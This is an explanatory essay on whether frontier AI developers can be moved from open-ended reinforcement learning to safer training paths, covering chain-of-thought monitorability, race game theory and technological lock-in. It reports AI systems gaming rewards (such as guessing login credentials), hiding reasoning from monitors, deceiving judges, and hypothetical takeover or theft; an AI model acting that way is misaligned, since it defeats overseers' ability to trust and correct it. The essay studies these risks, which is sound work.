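# Can AI development be moved onto a safer path when the money points the other way?

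## What a development path is, and why one may be safer than another

An AI development path is the family of training methods and designs that an industry keeps building on from one model to the next. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, have more than one path open to them. Their choice affects what a model can do, what it costs, and how well people can tell what it is doing. Since at least 2022, some AI safety researchers have argued that the easiest and most profitable path is also a dangerous one. Which path is safer is a separate question from whether anything could move competing companies onto it.

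### How developers train a language model

The leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. Developers train such a network instead of writing rules for it. An algorithm shows it examples, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions the network can do the task, but its ability is stored in billions of numbers, and its makers cannot tell how it works by reading them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

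In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that came next. In symbols, for a text with tokens t₁, …, tₙ, training lowers the sum of −log p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁) over all positions k. Training scores each prediction against the token the writer used, regardless of what follows. Predicting many kinds of text well takes far more than grammar, because the next word of a proof or a detective story depends on what is going on in it.

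A pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers change that in post-training, much of which uses reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, some procedure gives it a score called a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely, so nobody has to supply the right output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores derive from people's judgments of which answers were helpful or acceptable. Pure language modelling, as a development path, means training a model to predict human text and then tuning it with RLHF, so that it becomes helpful without gaining much capability.

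Open-ended reinforcement learning uses the same methods for a different purpose, which is to make the model more capable. It rewards the model for solving hard problems by whatever steps work. The model might earn the reward by writing a program that passes its tests, or by giving a mathematical answer that matches the known solution. Training now raises the expected reward of the whole sequence, R(t₁, …, tₙ), so it makes the first token more or less likely based on a result that may come thousands of tokens later.

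Much of the dispute is about the chain of thought, the steps a model writes on the way to an answer. Writing steps down helps because a standard network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and every later step can use the intermediate results already written. Users can get these steps from a pure language model by asking for them. Developers can also train a model to produce them by rewarding steps that end in a correct answer. Models trained this way are called reasoning models.

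A method becomes a development path when teams keep reusing it. A team that has built one model with a method already has the software, practice problems and scoring procedures, and knows which mistakes to avoid. The obvious next project is to use the same method with more computing power and harder tasks, even if nobody has compared the method with an untried alternative.

### Brandes's argument against open-ended reinforcement learning

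In September 2024 OpenAI described o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning (RL) to reason at length before answering, and by December it had announced a successor, o3. Little information about the training was public. In a forum post that December, *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* (2024), Nadav Brandes took the reports as a sign that the industry was leaving a relatively safe path for a more dangerous one. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean any AI with general knowledge, however strong or weak. He had defended the older path twenty months earlier in *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI* (2023).

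Brandes starts with the goal of the training. If no human has ever known some fact, and the fact has no bearing on how humans think, then learning it would not help a model predict human text. He draws a comparison with chess, where a program that learns to predict human players' moves ends up weaker than AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind laboratory trained simply to win. The human level of play had no significance for AlphaZero. Brandes granted that a language model could in theory pass human level, but he claims that imitation pushes only weakly in that direction, while rewards for solved problems push hard.

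Suppose two language models answer questions equally well, but the second can also write text that would let a later run of itself carry out a plan no human reader would understand. Next-token prediction gives the second model no better score, so training doesn't favour it. Under open-ended reinforcement learning, an early token's score depends on everything up to the end, so training strengthens early moves that set up later ones, which is planning. Brandes expected this to make strategic deception much more likely, because a system that can plan can also mislead over a long stretch.

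He then turns to the written reasoning. When the steps come from a model trained only to predict text, nothing in its training favours a private code. Once the reward depends on the final result, training reinforces any sequence of tokens that leads to that result, whether or not it shows how the model got there. If a developer also requires the steps to look logical, the model may settle on logical-looking steps that also carry extra information only the model can use. Monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing or about to do from what they can observe, would then fall even though there would still be plenty of text to read.

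Brandes's proposal still allowed for useful products. He wanted developers to gain capability by composition, in which ordinary software calls a plain language model many times, passes the results from call to call in plain English, and adds tools such as web search. A hidden plan would then have to fit inside a single call, which he thought would be much harder. Anyone can build such chains, but only a few companies can train a frontier model, so he hoped that chaining would progress faster. By the end of 2024 he admitted that he had perhaps been too optimistic about how much effort would go into it.

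The argument is weakest where it distinguishes RLHF from open-ended reinforcement learning. An unnamed machine-learning researcher who debated the post with Brandes asked why RLHF should be exempt, since it too departs from imitating human text. Brandes answered that planning helps a lot with complex problems but not much with writing a passage that a user will like, and that RLHF mostly draws out abilities the model already has. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the distinction one of purpose and degree. The researcher also mentioned synthetic data in passing, and that point has since become more important. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists text generated by other models among the training data. A model that imitates the output of a system trained by open-ended reinforcement learning is no longer tied to human writing in the way Brandes had in mind.

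Brandes has a mixed record as a forecaster. A reviewer later judged his 2023 essay somewhat wrong about agency, the capacity to make plans and carry them out, because language models did not develop it on their own and people deliberately built agents around them instead. The reviewer still thought language models could be a safe foundation for AI without agency, a goal that proposals such as Scientist AI have since taken up. Brandes was nearly exact in predicting that people would soon find chained systems worked better if someone trained the underlying model for the purpose, which he worried would reward agency. Reasoning models, which fit this prediction, arrived the following year.

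### Two replies, and what each one disputes

The machine-learning researcher disagreed about safety itself. This researcher preferred to reach any given level of capability with a weaker text model that learns to write out its reasoning, rather than a stronger one that works the answer out internally. As an example, the researcher imagined two models, GPT large and GPT small, doing sums in modular arithmetic such as 6 + 2 modulo 5, which is 3. After training on questions and answers alone, GPT large is very good at these sums and GPT small is poor at them. The developers then ask GPT small to solve each sum step by step and reward the entire chain of steps whenever the final answer is right, which lets GPT small catch up with GPT large.

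Both models now score the same, and the researcher thought GPT small much easier to oversee. GPT small could not do the sums before, so it probably uses its written steps to reach the answer rather than adding them to an answer it already had. Developers can check by swapping in plausible but wrong steps and seeing whether the answers get worse. They can also make hidden codes harder to sustain by occasionally paraphrasing the steps or translating them into another language. GPT large writes no comparable steps for an overseer to read. It may be computing something that only resembles modular arithmetic on familiar inputs, and an overseer would have no warning before it got a negative number wrong.

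Another participant in the thread doubted that the written steps reveal so much. They argued that the steps are a projection of reasoning that still happens inside the network, and that a model can learn to write a worthless justification followed by the bad action it justifies. Brandes asked why a readable chain of thought should require open-ended reinforcement learning, since a pure language model can write out its steps too. The researcher replied that an assistant trained on web text would never be very good at long chains of reasoning. A developer who wants high capability without rewarding the chain must get it from more powerful computation inside each pass through the network, which the researcher considered the most dangerous capability of all.

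The researcher and Brandes disagreed less than it seemed. The researcher agreed that adding reinforcement learning to a particular text model makes that model riskier, and gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and its reasoning version as an example. But the researcher compared methods at the same level of capability, arguing that economic and political incentives would keep capabilities research going anyway. Brandes wrote that the first priority should be not to exceed a dangerous level of capability, and that only then does it make sense to ask which method reaches the permitted level most transparently. He called it "a feature, not a bug" that systems without open-ended reinforcement learning would be much weaker.

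Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), agreed with Brandes completely but saw "approximately a 0% chance" of humanity stopping at pure language models. He expected OpenAI to carry on unless legislation stopped it, and he thought legislation was improbable because the case against the method was too weak to persuade the public or lawmakers. The training rewards models for following instructions and giving correct answers, which sounds about as safe as any method could. Customers also want a system that does their work, not one that tells them how to do it. Herd expected people to build agents even where the law forbade it, or to move to places where it did not.

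He was less pessimistic about the consequences than this suggests. He worried less about rewarding correct answers to questions than about rewarding results in the real world. He thought developers could probably make the existing approach safe without a major change of direction, though he was unsure. Brandes agreed that training on real-world results would be far more dangerous and feared that it would soon be common. He thought policymakers might be open to restrictions under the right conditions, but wanted to settle what each path implies before discussing what to advocate.

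So the researcher disputes which path is safer, and Herd disputes whether anyone can move the industry. If Brandes is right about safety, developers should change their use of open-ended reinforcement learning. If the researcher is right, they should keep that method and protect the readable text it works through. A campaign for pure language modelling at the same level of capability would then make matters worse, because it would push reasoning back inside the network. If Herd's forecast is correct, Brandes's ranking of the paths could still be right, but nobody could act on it. The two disputes are connected, because the researcher's ranking compares systems of equal capability, and that is the right comparison only if nobody can hold capability down. Someone who believes restraint is possible has good reason to prefer Brandes's ranking.

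### Cotra's path of least resistance

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, addressed both questions before the release of ChatGPT in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). Cotra imagined a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research at a computer. Alex first learns to predict what comes next in many kinds of data, then learns to imitate people, and finally goes through reinforcement learning on a wide range of difficult tasks, with some rewards from human judges and some from automatic measures such as game scores. In Brandes's terms, this stage is open-ended reinforcement learning despite the human judges, because its purpose is to make Alex as capable as possible.

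Cotra called this approach the baseline because every ingredient already existed. Developers had used next-word prediction for the language model GPT-3, imitation as a first step for the game-playing system AlphaStar, and human feedback to make models follow instructions. A team with enough money and computing power could start at once without learning anything fundamentally new. The safer candidates included giving feedback on a model's internal computation as well as its behaviour, and having AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems, for instance by debating each other. Nobody had yet trained a leading model with these methods. Cotra added that they might be less efficient even when they worked, which would tempt developers to cut corners.

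She thought the easy route unsafe because human judges make systematic mistakes. A model that understands its own training well can score higher by looking good to the judges than by being honest with them, and correcting the lapses they notice teaches it to avoid lapses they would notice. She concluded that a takeover by AI systems would be more likely than not if companies raced to build the most powerful models they could, the baseline method kept working at larger scale, and companies took only basic precautions. She assumed the first and third conditions to make the problem clear and did not predict that they would hold, so her argument gives a reason to make them false rather than a forecast of takeover.

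In the essay's *Appendices* (2022), she wrote that if humanity avoids a takeover, it will probably be because "we collectively got worried enough" about scaling up the baseline to leave this path of least resistance for a strategy designed to reduce the risk. Herd also thinks a change of course depends on persuasion, but is more sceptical than she is that persuasion will succeed.

Cotra could not describe simple experiments that would settle the matter, because the models of 2022 lacked the creativity and situational awareness to game their training. She compared the task to that of aliens expecting a human spaceship and trying to judge the danger by experimenting on mice. That obstacle has since become smaller, and developers now routinely look for models gaming their training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks when a model's chain of thought turns to how it will be graded,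 rewarded or monitored, and separately tracks when the model acts on those thoughts in a way that undermines the test. Such evidence can give people grounds for worry or relief that Cotra's readers did not have.

### What the industry did

Frontier developers took the path that Brandes had warned about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when models are used, whereas earlier gains had come largely from bigger models and more data. OpenAI says it uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to reason. Developers also took the step into real tasks that Brandes feared. Anthropic, for example, trains its models by reinforcement learning in environments where they operate a computer.

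Anthropic found that the rewards in some of those environments had accidentally favoured guessing login credentials. Related ways of gaming the reward then appeared in environments the model had not trained on. The company audited all its computer-use environments and removed the faulty ones from future training. The episode is a good example of one step in Brandes's argument, because a reward for results reinforced a method that nobody wanted. It lends less support to his fear of strategic deception. Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company and found no long-range strategic deception, though it took the model's skill at controlling its written reasoning as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

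The researcher had expected reasoning models to make stronger text models less attractive, so that developers would get their gains from readable steps, but developers pursued both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company's September announcement of its new model, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". It also acknowledges that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes this to the model's greater control over its written reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. The model still appears to have difficulty concealing its reasoning on complex tasks. This fits the logic of GPT small, that written steps are informative on tasks a model cannot do without them, and that there are fewer such tasks as models improve.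 Their number would fall faster with recurrent depth, a design that runs a model's internal layers repeatedly before any text appears.

People still dispute whether today's models have moved beyond imitation. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Steven Byrnes argued that language models still get their abilities almost entirely from imitating people, and that this is why they are not ruthless. He still expected artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be ruthless. He thought imitation alone would never take AI far beyond what humans have written, and that the market for systems that can go further is so large that someone will build them with another method, which searches for whatever actions achieve a goal. A commenter objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, which makes older evidence about the sources of ability unreliable. Later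 results add to the doubt. OpenAI reported that Astra had helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, where the best earlier bound was 240. Either the models now draw on more than imitation, or imitation can take them further than Byrnes thought. OpenAI did not say how much of the result came from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning.

### What a change of course would require

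The general question is whether an industry can give up a profitable method for a safer one when any company that switches alone stands to lose. The exchange between Brandes and his critics suggests that this would require enough decision-makers to agree on which method is safer, and to agree early enough to act. Worry alone is not sufficient, since Brandes and the researcher were both worried but would have pushed developers in different directions.

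Something would also have to make up for lost performance. Either the safer method does the work customers pay for, or laws, agreements or outside pressure change what is profitable. The change would also have to cover enough developers. Cotra expected that if enormously powerful systems are possible, someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, will race to build them, and everyone else will feel some pressure to get there first. Brandes thought so few companies can afford frontier training that they might coordinate, whereas only an international ban could stop people from chaining existing models together.

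Finally, outsiders would need a way to tell which path a developer is on. RLHF and open-ended reinforcement learning use the same techniques but differ in what they reward, so a promise to use only RLHF would be hard to check without access to the training itself. Brandes ran into a simple version of this problem in 2024, when he could find few credible reports of how OpenAI had trained the models that alarmed him.

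## How competition rewards the less safe choice

Whether a company should switch to a safer method on its own depends on how big an advantage the riskier method gives, how much danger it adds, and how much the company itself would lose in a disaster. A simple example with invented numbers shows how these combine.

### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each decides once whether to build safely or fast. If both build safely, they have equal chances of winning and the risk of disaster is 5%. If only one goes fast, it wins 80% of the time and the risk is 20%. If both go fast, their chances are equal again and the risk is 30%. A disaster destroys the prize, and each developer also loses an amount L, whoever caused it.

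A developer's expected payoff is its chance of winning, times the chance of no disaster, times 100, minus the risk of disaster times L. For example, two safe developers each expect 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 − 0.05L, or 47.5 − 0.05L.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Expected payoff | L = 50 | L = 150 | L = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 47.5 − 0.05L | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| Fast | Safe | 64 − 0.2L | 54 | 34 | 14 |
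| Safe | Fast | 16 − 0.2L | 6 | −14 | −34 |
| Fast | Fast | 35 − 0.3L | 20 | −10 | −40 |

Against a safe rival, going fast raises expected prize money by 16.5 and risk by 15 percentage points. It is worthwhile if the added expected loss, 0.15L, is less than 16.5, which means L must be below 110. Against a fast rival, going fast raises expected prize money by 19 and risk by 10 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if L is below 190.

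If L is below 110, going fast is therefore better whatever the rival does, even though both developers would do better if both built safely. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If L is between 110 and 190, each developer should do whatever the other does. This is called a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters must work together to catch a stag, but any of them can catch a rabbit alone. If L is above 190, building safely is always better.

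In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise achieves little because each developer gains by breaking it, so something has to change the payoffs. If L, the developer's own loss from a disaster, is 50, a penalty of more than 14 for going fast would make safety the better choice whatever the rival does. A penalty between 9 and 14 would create a stag hunt. Making developers pay for the harm they cause would work similarly, because L leaves out everyone else's losses, which could be far larger.

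In the stag hunt, nobody has to punish developers for building unsafely, provided each trusts the other to build safely. At L = 120 a developer should build safely only if it thinks the rival is at least 82% likely to do the same, but at L = 180, 9% is enough. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, similarly argues that the hard part of a treaty against building superintelligence is verification and assurance, and that enforcement is strictly speaking unnecessary.

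When L is above 190, the remaining danger is that a developer underestimates the risk, or its own losses, and goes fast against its own interest. The remedy is to give both developers good information. A developer that puts L at 250 will build safely, but it still faces a 20% risk of disaster if its rival puts L at 50.

### Many teams and a sliding scale of caution

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a contest in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability matter much more than anything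 a team can gain by reducing safety.

The model also includes enmity, e, which represents hostility between teams. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The two-developer example corresponds to e = 100/(100 + L), so a larger L has the same effect as lower enmity.

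Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In their simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so teams choose complete safety if μ is at least en, and s = μ/(en) otherwise. In the second case, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and with their hostility.

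The paper solves two further cases, in which teams know only their own capability or know everyone's. Its formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race in this model is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and its level of safety is s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the hostility between teams. With a close rival, it takes almost no precautions. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams gamble by skimping on safety. This can be more dangerous than knowing everyone's capabilities if skimping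 greatly improves a team's chance of winning and hostility is low. Adding teams can even reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and capability strongly affects who wins, because the winner among many teams is rarely a weak one.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the earlier finding about the number of competitors. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and they shift towards speed when the same resources are split among more firms. Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge and to build trust, and favouring technical approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. Favouring such approaches would mean choosing a development path for its effect on the race, in addition to any safety the method itself offers.

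### When rivals can watch and respond

Teams in the 2013 model choose once, but companies can adjust their speed as they go. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can race, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, which is slower than the top speed of development, set at 1. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, a disaster can end both firms' profits. A firm's profit rises at a rate α with its own progress and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

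Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make an all-out race as valuable as it is under the real, changing risk. If this hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. If it is above (1 − g)α, firms can sustain pacing (slowing down so that safety can keep up), and an unconditional race is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two values, either can happen. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that always races earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing throughout, although both firms would earn more if both paced.

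These regions resemble the three cases of the two-developer example, except that at the low end the two firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together. They would not want an agreement there, so any restraint would have to come from people outside the firms who share the risk. Even where pacing is an equilibrium, a leader that has already gone far beyond the safe level may keep racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain.

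In this model, knowing about rivals helps keep firms careful, which seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*. The difference is that firms can now respond to what they learn. Knowing that a rival is close tempts a team to cut corners in a single contest, but over a longer period the prospect of being found out can keep both firms careful. Cheating becomes more attractive if a company can develop an AI model internally for a long time before anyone else sees it, because it can build a large lead before its rival reacts.

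### People playing the race for money

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behave in such a contest. Pairs of online participants played companies in a technological race. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and players who tied split it.

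Choosing Unsafe carried a private risk, because a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 choices that 338 of them made from the second round onwards.

The results supported neither preregistered hypothesis. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The 10% group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small-to-moderate difference (about a third of a standard deviation) that was barely statistically significant. The researchers added that group later, and it had a much larger share of South Africans than the other two.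 In regressions that controlled for nationality and other differences, the level of risk had no significant effect.

The rules may explain why even a maximum risk of 90% deterred so few people. In a nine-round race where both players otherwise choose Safe, a single Unsafe choice turns a tie into a win and adds only a 10% chance of losing everything.

Players' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if their opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. This was the clearest pattern, though it came from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is much weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe rose by about a third for each step further behind they were. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's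 first move. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

A game like this can show that people respond to risk-taking by taking risks themselves, even when nobody has a grudge and only a few pounds are at stake. It can't show how strongly companies would react, since they have boards, regulators, reputations and years to think. It also leaves out the central feature of the AI case, because a setback in the game hurts only the winner and a real disaster could hurt everyone. The game makes it plausible that frontier developers would imitate a careless rival, but it provides little evidence of how they would respond to a shared danger.

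### Does a developer who expects disaster gain by winning?

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that people call AI development an arms race without checking the payoffs. In Grace's version of an arms race, building weapons costs 1, and a player with more weapons than the other takes everything the other owns, worth 10. Each player is then better off building, whatever the other does. In her "suicide race", anyone who builds destroys what both players own. Winning is worth nothing, so a rival is no reason to enter the race.

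Her third game lies between these. If building brings disaster half the time, a lone builder expects −1 and two builders expect −6 each. A player who holds back against a builder expects −10, and two who hold back get 0. Each player therefore does best by copying the other, as in the stag hunt. With her payoffs, building is better whatever the other player does when the chance of disaster is below 45%, and never better when it is above 90%. Grace invented the numbers and does not claim to know which game developers are in. She argues that developers cannot simply assume they are in an arms race.

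Friends of Grace objected that if someone else is going to build the technology anyway, even a small chance of survival makes it important who controls the result. Grace answered with a spreadsheet. In one scenario, the rival puts everything into speed, unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and half of a player's safety work also makes the rival safer. The player's best choice is still to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, because a safer rival is worth more than the lost chance. This result depends heavily on how much of the safety work carries over to the rival, and if the rival ignored it, this reason for holding back would disappear.

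*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion to Grace's. In its model, a catastrophe that hits every player, whoever causes it, cancels out when each player compares its options, so all of them race however large the catastrophe would be. This can happen in the two-developer example if the risk stays at 20% when a second developer goes fast, instead of rising to 30%. Against a fast rival, going fast then brings 40 − 0.2L and building safely brings 16 − 0.2L. Going fast is better by 24 for any value of L, so there is no longer a case in which safety always wins. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much one developer's restraint lowers the total risk while others keep going fast.

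Even then, L matters against a rival that is willing to be safe. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a model of this kind, in which a second builder adds no danger. If W is the value of winning and D is the harm from doom, the game becomes a stag hunt once the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%. According to the post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have publicly given estimates at least that high. A commenter replied that a decision-maker who hopes superintelligence will bring a vastly longer life may value winning much more highly. The model compares building with not building at all, but a company deciding how fast to go needs to know how much risk the extra speed adds, which may be much less than the total.

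Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, above a critical market size, firms in their model race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. The two-developer example has a milder version of this problem. At L = 150, two fast developers each expect to lose 10, but a developer that switches to safety while the other stays fast expects to lose 14.

In *Against racing to AGI*, which is mainly about states, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make the most sustained case against racing. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint against a racing rival 0. They lower the value of mutual racing to 1, because haste raises several separate risks and leaves less time for safety research on each generation of systems. They also lower the value of racing alone to 3, because a lead may be too small, or too easy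 for a rival to steal, to give lasting dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

At that point the numbers don't fully support the paper's case, because racing is worth the same as restraint if the rival holds back and more if the rival races, so a player never does worse by racing. The paper uses the numbers only to rank the outcomes, and its argument depends on its next claim, that a player's restraint makes the rival less likely to race. That claim is easier to accept where rivals can see each other's restraint, as Fudenberg and Koh's results on hidden development suggest. The paper takes no position on what a player should do if the rival is certain to race regardless, a case it treats as unrealistic.

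How well the prisoner's dilemma describes companies depends largely on the kind of disaster. A company can lose no more than it owns, so in an accident that harms outsiders, its loss L may be far smaller than the damage, and the prisoner's dilemma is a fair description. In a disaster that could kill the company's own leaders and staff, L is much larger and Grace's argument is stronger. But the leaders have to believe that the danger is real and that slowing down would reduce it.

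### Where the market rewards safety

Customers sometimes make the safer choice the profitable one. A customer-service system that invents facts about a product or insults people is bad for business, and so is one that refuses reasonable questions. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to train out these faults even without a law or agreement. If customers' distrust cut the fast developer's chance of beating a safe rival from 80% to 60%, the two cut-offs in the example would fall from 110 and 190 to about 3 and 30. Safety would then be the better choice even for a developer with little to lose in a disaster.

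Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* describes how this agreement might end. In his scenario, early faults become rarer, and some people conclude that the market takes care of safety. Later systems do scientific research and manage money, and some fake their data or steal. Developers penalise the misbehaviour they catch, and the number of known incidents falls. The systems may have become honest or, as Cotra warned, better at avoiding notice. Neither customers nor a company deciding whether to release a more powerful model can tell which from the falling number alone.

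Karnofsky offers this as an illustration and thinks the details are very unlikely to match the future. The economic point does not depend on those details, because buyers can reward a developer only for safety they can observe. Buyers also have less reason to pay to prevent harm to other people, even when they can see it coming. A system that reliably finds software flaws may fully satisfy its owner while making everyone else's computers less secure. Similarly, a customer who gets a correct answer has little reason to pay more for a model whose reasoning people can follow.

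## How an industry becomes tied to one technical approach

Even a developer with no rivals might hesitate to change its method, because its software, staff and equipment all suit the one it already uses. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that where an industry ends up depends on past events as well as on present costs and preferences. For example, Puffert explains in *Path Dependence* that the usual distance between railway rails, 4 feet 8½ inches, comes from horse-drawn coal carts at a few mines near Newcastle. George Stephenson kept that width when he built early steam railways, and later lines matched the ones they had to connect with. Engineers have mostly favoured broader track, but their preference has had little effect on the width used.

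### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled the idea mathematically in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks whichever of two technologies is worth more to it at that moment. Some adopters prefer one technology and some the other, but each adoption makes the chosen technology more attractive to later adopters, for instance because its makers learn to build it better or more people know how to use it.

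Suppose the adopters are AI developers choosing between a safer training method and a riskier rival. Half of them value the safer method 10 units more, and the other half value the rival 10 units more. Every earlier adopter adds half a unit to a method's worth. If the safer method has s adopters so far and the rival has r, a developer who prefers the safer method will still choose the rival when

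0.5r > 10 + 0.5s, which means r − s > 20.

A lead of 20 adopters cancels this developer's preference, and at a lead of 21 everybody chooses the rival. Every new adopter then adds to the lead, so nothing within the model can reverse it, a result called lock-in. The safer method could win in the same way by getting more than 20 adopters ahead.

Until then, the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like the difference between heads and tails in a series of tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide to the mathematics, treats the lead as a random walk that must hit one limit or the other. In this example that takes somewhat more than 400 adoptions on average, and nobody can tell in advance which method will win. Small early differences matter a lot. If the rival starts with ten adopters and the safer method with none, the safer method's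 chance of winning drops from a half to about a quarter. If they start level but 52% of arrivals prefer the rival, its chance is about one in six.

Neither outcome is worse overall here, because half the adopters are disappointed either way. Arthur also gave an example in which everyone has the same preferences and the worse technology wins. The value of each technology to a new adopter depends on how many people have already adopted it:

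| Earlier adopters of that technology | 0 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First technology | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| Second technology | 4 | 10 | 19 | 34 |

The first adopter chooses between a technology worth 10 and a second worth 4, and picks the one worth 10. That makes the first technology slightly better for the next adopter, while the second is still worth only 4. Nobody ever tries the second technology, although after 100 adoptions it would have been worth 34 to a newcomer, compared with 20 for the first after the same number.

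AI fits the model imperfectly. Only a handful of companies train frontier AI systems, so the adopters have to include individual projects, engineers, toolmakers and customers, and one large company's decision can count as many adoptions. The model also leaves harm to outsiders out of a method's value, as do the payoffs in the two-developer race, so an industry could lock itself into a dangerous method that suits every company using it.

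### Light water reactors

Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) illustrates this theory with the history of nuclear power. Most reactors need a coolant, which carries heat away from the fuel, and a moderator, which slows neutrons to sustain the chain reaction. Light water reactors use ordinary water for both. Other designs use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or gas with graphite. According to Cowan, light water dominates the market even though it is considered inferior.

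He attributed this largely to the US Navy, which adopted light water early and developed it extensively for submarines. Light water therefore had a long head start when a civilian market appeared, and it was entrenched by the time other designs were ready. The navy's needs had little to do with generating cheap electricity, so for power companies its choice was much like one of Arthur's historical accidents. But the early lead came from government funding rather than a string of independent buyers.

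Cowan's case is hard to prove because the other designs never received as much development, so nobody knows how good they would have become. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety*, a later study, makes a claim more relevant to AI. It argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer type of reactor even after severe accidents, and it attributes light water's dominance to American politics, the nuclear industry's interests and accumulated know-how. If so, a disaster is not always enough to move an industry onto another path. Operators can respond by adding safety equipment to their existing design, which costs less than starting again.

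### The objection from Liebowitz and Margolis

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that markets often get stuck with inferior technologies. They argued that a lasting choice may be as good as any alternative, or may turn out badly when nobody could have known better. They counted such a choice as a market failure only if people knew of a better option, could have adopted it for less than it was worth, and still did not. They found no convincing case of this.

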